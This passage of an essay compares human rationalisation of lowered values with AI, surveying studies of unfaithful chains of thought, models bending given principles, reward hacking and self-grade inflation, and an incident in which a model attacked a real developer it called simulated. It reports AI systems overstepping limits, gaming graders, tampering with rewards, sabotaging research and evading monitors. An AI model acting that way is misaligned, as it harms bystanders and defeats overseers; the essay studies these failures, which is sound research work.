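Nothing so far implies that people who revise their values become terrible people. The woman made excuses but still gave £800. If Goodhart's Curse fully applied to her, we would expect her to find a way to feel generous without helping the charities. Revisions can also be improvements, and people often reverse the bad ones when a friend objects.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that an unrestricted version of the Curse would apply to humans too. On that version, if an agent optimizes slightly wrong values hard enough, we should expect the result to be about as valuable as a random arrangement of matter, however high it scores on those values. Most people would then be "paperclippers" to one another, meaning that each would fill the universe with things the others find worthless. They would also be paperclippers to their own later selves, since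 reading a book or falling in love might change their values slightly. People could safely trust only their present selves. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks that plenty of humans would create something far better than paperclips.

People revise their values all the time, often for bad reasons, and those around them usually get by. Small errors in values clearly aren't always ruinous at the level of power that people have now. This makes value revision more awkward for Yudkowsky's side than it first seems. If human values never changed, one could say that people treat each other decently because their values happen to be exactly right.

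Values that lead to good conduct in ordinary circumstances might still be ruinous if their holders had far more power. Carlsmith cites Scott Alexander's observation that moral systems agree about everyday cases, such as giving to charity, and diverge wildly in extreme ones. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, could run a food bank together for years. But if they controlled the universe, the classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss, while the negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. We could learn very little about this difference from watching them run the food bank.

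Slow drift also adds up if nobody corrects it. Suppose a person starts with a rule of giving 10% and lowers the figure by a fiftieth each year. They would be giving 8.2% after ten years, a change few of their friends would notice, and 1.3% after a hundred. An AI that revised itself at the same rate once a day would reach 1.3% in 100 days. How often someone outside checks the standard therefore matters at least as much as the size of each revision.

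### Where humans and AI systems differ

Turner's argument is about people, so it supports conclusions about AI only if AI systems acquire and keep values in a similar way. Pope thinks they do. He told AXRP that both brains and language models learn mostly by predicting what comes next, with rewards directing the result, and that the best way to align an AI is to copy the process that gives people their values. He compared this to having a painter copy a painting instead of photographing it, because the painter also reproduces things nobody thought to record, such as the texture of the brushstrokes. If he is right, developers who copied the process would probably also copy the human tendency to justify oneself.

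Steven Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, disagrees about what makes people kind. He proposes that human brains have an innate "Approval Reward", which makes us feel good when people we are paying attention to seem pleased with us, and eventually when we only imagine that they would be. He thinks most of what we want to want is whatever would impress our friends and idols. His example is people who take a high-paying job in order to give the money away. Most people used to assume that such people really wanted the perks, and he suspects the practice spread because a community formed that admired it.

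On this account, people's kindness and their readiness to revise their values both come from the reward they get from approval. The woman's friends might have kept her to 10% if they admired large gifts, while her colleague's easy approval of 2% would have made her more likely to give less. Approval gives people no particular reason to keep the values they have, and Byrnes thinks this is why they regard changing their goals as normal. An AI that plans ahead without any such reward would usually try to preserve its goals, for the reason Omohundro gave. It would have little use for excuses and no built-in reason to be kind, so we could learn very little about it from the human case.

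Byrnes grants that language models behave somewhat as if they had Approval Reward, because they learn by imitating people, but he says he can't tell whether this will last as they become more capable. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he predicted that future AI would rely on reinforcement learning instead of imitation and would treat people as a resource to exploit. One of his readers thought the systems that replace language models were more likely to be about as safe or safer, because dangerous products are hard to sell. If future systems resemble today's language models, we should expect them to inherit both human decency and the human habit of making excuses, though not necessarily in the same proportions as in people.

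Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), does not rely on the comparison with humans. He accepts for the sake of argument that an AI optimizing the long-term future with slightly wrong values would destroy nearly everything of value. But he thinks developers should build AI systems that follow instructions and reject chances to seize power, and the values of such systems can be less precise. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty in training but differs from it in some cases outside it. The second AI may still behave well in the cases that matter, just as two honest people can disagree about unusual cases of lying.

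His reason is that a principle like honesty works more like a filter than like a goal. An honest person rules out dishonest acts and chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest act possible, so they put less pressure on the exact definition of honesty. Carlsmith notes that people have argued that slight errors in long-term goals are fatal but haven't made a comparable case about filters. He still calls relying on AI systems with strange motives "extremely scary", partly because new opportunities for power could change how they behave, much as power corrupts people.

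A filter can fail if the agent it restricts is able to loosen it. The woman's 10% rule was a filter, since any gift of £4,000 or more would have passed. She never tried to maximize her giving, and the rule failed because she lowered the threshold to £800. An AI that can reinterpret its own restrictions could weaken them in the same way without searching for extreme plans.

Several other differences make AI systems more worrying than people. An AI system may consider far more options than any human, and someone could copy one mistaken revision into thousands of systems at once. People who talk themselves into something usually live among others who have about as much power and can refuse to go along with it, but a superintelligent AI might have no such equals.

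But if an AI lowers its own standard, its designers still have their original target to measure it against. They can also save a copy of the model before it changes and ask both versions the same questions. The woman's friends could have made that comparison only if they had questioned her in June.

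## Apply the questions to language models

Researchers have begun to make comparisons like these with language models. They can run the same model hundreds of times, change one sentence of its instructions and see whether its answer changes. They can also read its *chain of thought*, the text that many models write while working towards an answer. In most of the experiments so far, researchers have found models misdescribing the facts or their own reasons. A few experiments come closer to showing that a model's standard changed.

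### Explaining an answer that someone else suggested

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the options. The hint was either an expert's supposed opinion or a tag in the prompt marking the correct choice. A third version, which changed the most answers, made it look as though the model had already picked an option, and the user asked it to explain why. This closely resembles Hall and colleagues' clipboard trick, which got people to defend moral opinions they had never expressed.

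When a model switched to the hinted option, its chain of thought often argued for that option without mentioning the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin wanted to know whether they could detect this from the model's internal activity. They trained probes, small programs that learn to predict something from that activity, on cases where the chain of thought left out the hint.

The probes could partly predict a switch before the model wrote any reasoning. They ranked a case where the hint was about to change the answer above one where it wasn't 65% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes on the model's activity at the end of its reasoning, to tell whether an answer that matched the hint depended on it. These probes did better than GPT-5-nano, a small model that was given the whole chain of thought.

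In one test, a probe identified which option the hint favoured with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing in the middle, then rose to 95% near the end. This suggests that the model returns to the hint as it gets close to an answer. It doesn't prove that the hint decides the answer, because probes could often recover the hint even when the model had ignored it.

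In these cases the model's answer changed, and its explanation left out the cause. Following an expert's suggestion can be sensible, so the fault is in the explanation, as it was when the woman blamed the boiler. The results contain no evidence that the models changed their criteria for a correct answer.

### Keeping the principles and bending them

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained five versions of a small model, Llama 3 8B. One learned to comply with harmful requests. The other four learned to recommend risky options, safe options, immediate rewards and delayed rewards, respectively. They then tested each version with a prompt containing a "constitution", a list of principles calling for the opposite of what that version had learned.

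Over ten rounds of training, the models followed these principles less and less, and their justifications became more strained. In one chain of thought, a model argued that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people and so raise awareness of racism. Another model, whose principles required it to favor the greatest long-term benefit, recommended the immediate reward, arguing that "I may not even need it in a year".

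Howe and Carroll used a larger model to score how motivated each piece of reasoning was, from 1 to 5. One of the researchers also scored 50 examples by hand, and 46 of those scores were within a point of the model's. They ran each experiment only once, so it is hard to say how much the results would vary. In their main prompt, they also asked the model what it thought the right response was before it worked through the principles, which somewhat encourages it to justify itself. When they simply told the models to follow the principles, compliance improved, but in most settings it still declined with training.

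The design's best feature is that it pairs opposite preferences. One model was trained to take risks and the other to be cautious, and each produced reasons for its trained preference when its principles required the opposite. So the bias came from the training, not the subject matter.

The models did what their training rewarded, so they didn't Goodhart the reward. They didn't revise the principles either, because they had never held them before the test. They wrote as though they accepted the principles, then misapplied them, much as Batson's participants did with fairness. If training gave the models a new standard, it did so before they had anything to excuse.

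Howe and Carroll also distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. A chain of thought is unfaithful if it misreports how the model reached its answer, for example by leaving out the hint. An accurate chain of thought can still mislead a reader if the reasoning itself is biased towards a conclusion. In that case, perfect access to the model's internal reasoning wouldn't be enough, because the reader would find the same bad arguments there.

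These arguments can be persuasive. Howe and Carroll had an untrained copy of Llama 3 8B check whether answers followed the principles. In a growing number of cases, it spotted a violation when it saw only the answer but approved the same answer when it also saw the reasoning. The larger model made this mistake in at most 2 of about 60 cases. The small checker's approval is a poor proxy for compliance, but the training never rewarded the models for getting it. If a company picked its models by how often such a checker approved their answers, it would be Goodharting.

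### Calling a real person simulated

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, discovered that AI agents had gone far beyond their instructions during a test of their hacking skills. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack a software developer who had nothing to do with the test, and described this person as simulated.

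In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with simulated tools, so that the model's actions could not reach anyone. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications, which said or implied that the developer was a real person outside the test. They then either let Mythos 5 continue or asked it about the situation.

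Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope once it had about four clarifications, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and conduct in Mythos 5 and two of the others.

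Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of plainly bad argument that models gave about whether the developer was real. All 15 supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers keep such files. In 34%, it argued that the exercise must have a reliable solution and that the developer must therefore be part of the exercise, which assumes that attacking the developer was the solution. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial.

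The researchers take this one-sidedness as evidence of motivated reasoning, but by itself it is weaker evidence than it looks. The developer was real, so any wrong answer had to be that the developer was simulated. A bad argument for a true conclusion is also easier to overlook. Two other findings are stronger evidence. Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments than less capable models from the same company, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. And when the researchers questioned it after each step of the task, it called the developer simulated more often as the task went on, though the evidence didn't support this. A better test would copy Howe and Carroll's opposed pairs by finding a task that the model could complete only if the developer were real. If its errors then ran the other way, it would be hard to doubt that the task was causing them.

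Mythos 5 seems to have changed its account of the facts but kept its standard. If it had revised its standard to allow attacks on strangers, it would not have needed to treat this one as simulated. The woman's excuse about the boiler worked the same way.

However, a standard that appears only when someone asks about it may have little effect on what a model does. In many of its attacks, Mythos 5 never considered whether it might harm anyone. In 100 other simulated scenarios, it carried an attack through to the last stage 60% of the time. When it stopped short, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its training in good conduct may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, Mythos 5 had a standard that influenced its answers but hardly influenced its work, rather than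 replacing one standard with another over time. That would fit shard theory's picture of values that are active only in some situations.

Newer Anthropic models attacked in at most 1% of runs. They also suspected more often that their alignment was being tested, so the improvement may partly come from behaving better when observed, as Batson's participants did when they became fairer in front of a mirror.

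Goodharting may still have occurred at another level, in training. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks and so favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the task continue. Their evidence is indirect, since they don't know how Anthropic trained the model. If they are right, the developers used finished tasks as a proxy for good work and got a model that finishes tasks by misjudging its situation. Anthropic has assessed four separate incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic found a similar bias in Mythos 5's reasoning, and that its monitor would probably have missed one of these incidents because the model had explained its actions away.

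### Models that mark their own work

When Africa and Ting rewarded small models based on the grades they gave themselves, the grades rose far above the quality of the work. Their theory explains why this was likely. If honest work earns at most r, which is less than 1, a model that awards itself 1 earns at least 1 − r more each time, however bad the work is. For example, if honest summaries earn 0.20, the model gains 0.80.

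Africa and Ting's experiment is a good example for others to follow because it includes a condition in which the models graded themselves but the grade had no effect. The instructions were the same in both conditions, so only the reward can explain why the models overrated their summaries more when the grade counted. The rest of the inflation is harder to interpret because accuracy was measured with ROUGE, which counts how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, so a decent summary in different words can score badly.

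This is clearly causal Goodharting. The models could do it without giving up on the task. One model, Mistral-7B, inflated its grades while still getting 75% of its arithmetic right.

Hedonistic self-modification would also require the model to have changed how it judges summaries. Researchers could check by showing it pairs of summaries by other writers and asking which is better. If it still picked the good ones, it would have learned to write high numbers without changing how it ranks summaries. If it now rated good and bad summaries equally, its standard may have changed, much as the woman's did when she came to rank £800 equal to £4,000, but the researchers would still have to rule out that training had only made it worse at reading summaries.

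### Cheating that stays in the exam hall

Models in training often find ways to get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) studied what happens if nobody prevents it. They trained a large Anthropic model on 80 environments in which they knew it could cheat, and called the result Hacker-Opus.

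Hacker-Opus learned to cheat in training, then did much worse things to get a high score. In simulated tests, it attacked outside systems to get an answer key and was willing to tamper with its own reward. The version from before this training never made such attacks. But when a test had no obvious grader and misconduct would earn nothing, Hacker-Opus seemed well behaved. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or obtain rewards beyond the task at hand.

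Unlike Mythos 5, Hacker-Opus didn't depend on a false story about its targets. In one simulation, it attacked an outside system after describing that system as real. In another, it read notes by an earlier agent that had considered a similar attack and stopped for ethical reasons, but it went ahead anyway. In its chain of thought, it openly expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or score highly.

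From the developers' point of view, this is Goodharting without rationalization. The model's own goals are less clear. OpenAI defines reward-seeking as working out what a grader rewards and acting accordingly. It intends this definition to cover both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. If Hacker-Opus values approval for its own sake, its training has given it a new target, at least in graded tasks.

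Hacker-Opus might also have learned a rule that anything goes in a test. Dana used a similar rule at the newsstand, when she decided that keeping extra change was how the game worked. We could check by asking Hacker-Opus to judge another model that had cheated in a test. If it condemned the other model, it would have the habit of cheating but no principle permitting it. If it approved, we would still need to know whether it had adopted the principle because of its own cheating.

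An earlier experiment at Anthropic turned out differently. In November 2025, Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also became misaligned in other ways, according to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a follow-up by Golechha, Black and Bloom at AISI. Anthropic's model cooperated with malicious users and attempted sabotage, including of the code for the research paper about it. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations that resembled the training, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

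We can't tell from the comparison alone why the misconduct spread in one experiment but stayed within graded tasks in the other, because the experiments used different models and training environments. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because in both cases the model could look fine in one setting and behave badly in another.

Anthropic also found that it could prevent the spread by presenting reward hacking as acceptable in the training prompts. The model still learned to hack but didn't become misaligned more generally. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

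Someone who believes in dissonance theory might compare this to Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment, in which students changed their opinions less when they were paid $20 to lie than when they were paid $1. Permission might have the same effect as the $20. A model that has permission to cheat has nothing to justify, so its values can stay as they were.

A simpler explanation is that permission to cheat changes what the model learns from training. Without permission, every reward for cheating also rewards doing something the developers wouldn't want, while with permission the same reward is for doing something allowed. This also better explains how far the misconduct spread. A model excusing its cheating would only have to decide that cheating was all right, and cooperating with criminals wouldn't help it do that. Similarly, we would expect the woman who gave 2% to think more highly of small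 gifts, not to start stealing from charities.

### GPT-4o's opinion of Vladimir Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the essay-writing task that psychologists use to study dissonance. They asked it to write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or, as a control, one about the normal distribution in statistics. They then told it to set the essay aside and give its true opinion of Putin's leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic record and his vision.

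In the first study (150 runs), the ratings moved strongly toward the essay's position. In the second (900 runs), the researchers either ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay or said it could choose freely, adding that one kind would be more useful to them. The table gives the average rating in standard deviations, and higher figures are more favourable to Putin.

| Essay | Ordered to write it | Told it could choose |
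|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Compared with the control essays, the apparent choice moved the ratings a little under 0.3 standard deviations further in each direction. The researchers had another model rate the essays' quality to check whether GPT-4o had written better ones when it could choose. Differences in quality didn't explain the effect.

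Lehr and colleagues note that these effects are far larger than those in experiments on people. But 150 runs of one model probably differ much less from each other than 150 people do, so the same change in opinion will look much bigger when measured in standard deviations. GPT-4o's strong sensitivity to choice is also odd, since Vaidis and colleagues found no such effect in people. GPT-4o has presumably learned from many descriptions of the classic experiments, and may be reproducing the behavior described in textbooks.

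In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated the first study three times with a new condition, in which the user supplied the essay. GPT-4o's ratings shifted toward the essay's view whether the model wrote the essay or the user supplied it. Favourable text about Putin is therefore enough to produce favourable ratings of him, even when the model has done nothing it needs to justify.

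This is a serious problem for the first study but less so for the second, because Cummins and colleagues didn't vary the choice. They argue that small, arbitrary changes to a prompt can greatly affect a model's output, and that the wording about choice may be one such change. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues answered that they had new data against the criticism and had only ever claimed that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance. Researchers could settle the matter by crossing the two designs, so that a user sometimes supplies the essay after offering the model a choice. Testing dozens of wordings of the offer would also help.

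Whatever the cause, GPT-4o's opinion of one man changed, but its standard for judging leaders may have stayed the same. The researchers could have tested this by asking about an invented leader with a similar record, or by asking how heavily to weigh economic growth against political repression. The change in opinion would probably not carry over to a new conversation, which would start without the essay.

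### How to show that a standard changed because it excuses conduct

None of these experiments shows a self-justifying value revision. To find one, researchers would need to measure a model's standard before and after the model falls short of it. They would also need to train several copies of the same model to rule out other reasons for a change.

Suppose researchers ask a model how wrong it is for an assistant to skip parts of a document it was told to read in full, and the model answers 8 out of 10. They then train four copies of the model and ask each copy the same question about another assistant. The scores in the table are invented and show what we should expect if only one cause were at work.

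| What the copy does in training | Seeing examples lowers the standard | Being rewarded for the act lowers it | Needing an excuse lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips pages against instructions, for a reward | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Skips pages with permission, for a reward | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Studies records of another assistant skipping pages against instructions | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Reads everything, for a reward | 8 | 8 | 8 |

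The second copy plays the same role as inoculation prompting in Anthropic's experiment, and the third plays the same role as the essays that Cummins and colleagues supplied. If only the first copy became more lenient, neither the examples alone nor the rewards alone could explain the change.

The first copy might still have learned more broadly that instructions don't matter. To check, the researchers should ask it about other kinds of misconduct, such as inventing a quotation. If it has become more lenient about many of them, that would suggest it has learned to disregard instructions, since an excuse for skipping pages wouldn't need to cover anything else.

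The training must never reward the verdict itself, or the model may learn to write lenient answers, as Africa and Ting's models learned to write high grades. The researchers should ask in a new conversation that doesn't mention the model's own conduct. Checking its internal activity with probes would also be worthwhile, in case it has recognised the test and is giving the answer it thinks they want. They would need a probe that tracks how bad the model considers an act, rather than one trained to detect hints, and that probe could also make errors.

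A model doesn't have to feel guilty for this to happen. Suppose that a copy which thinks skipping pages is wrong sometimes goes back to read them, which takes longer and loses it some reward. A copy that has come to think skipping is fine never goes back. Training would then favour the lenient standard because it permits skipping, much as relief from guilt may have favoured the woman's 2% rule. Järviniemi and colleagues propose something similar for beliefs about facts, and it could apply to standards too. If the model has permission to skip pages, it has no reason to go back, so there would be no such pressure on the second copy.

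Finally, the researchers could test the model as a pay rise would test the woman. Suppose the model read 20 pages of each 40-page document in training and now says that reading half of each document is enough. The researchers could give it a 100-page document, with no reward for finishing early, and see whether it reads 50 pages or stops at 20 and decides that a fifth is enough.
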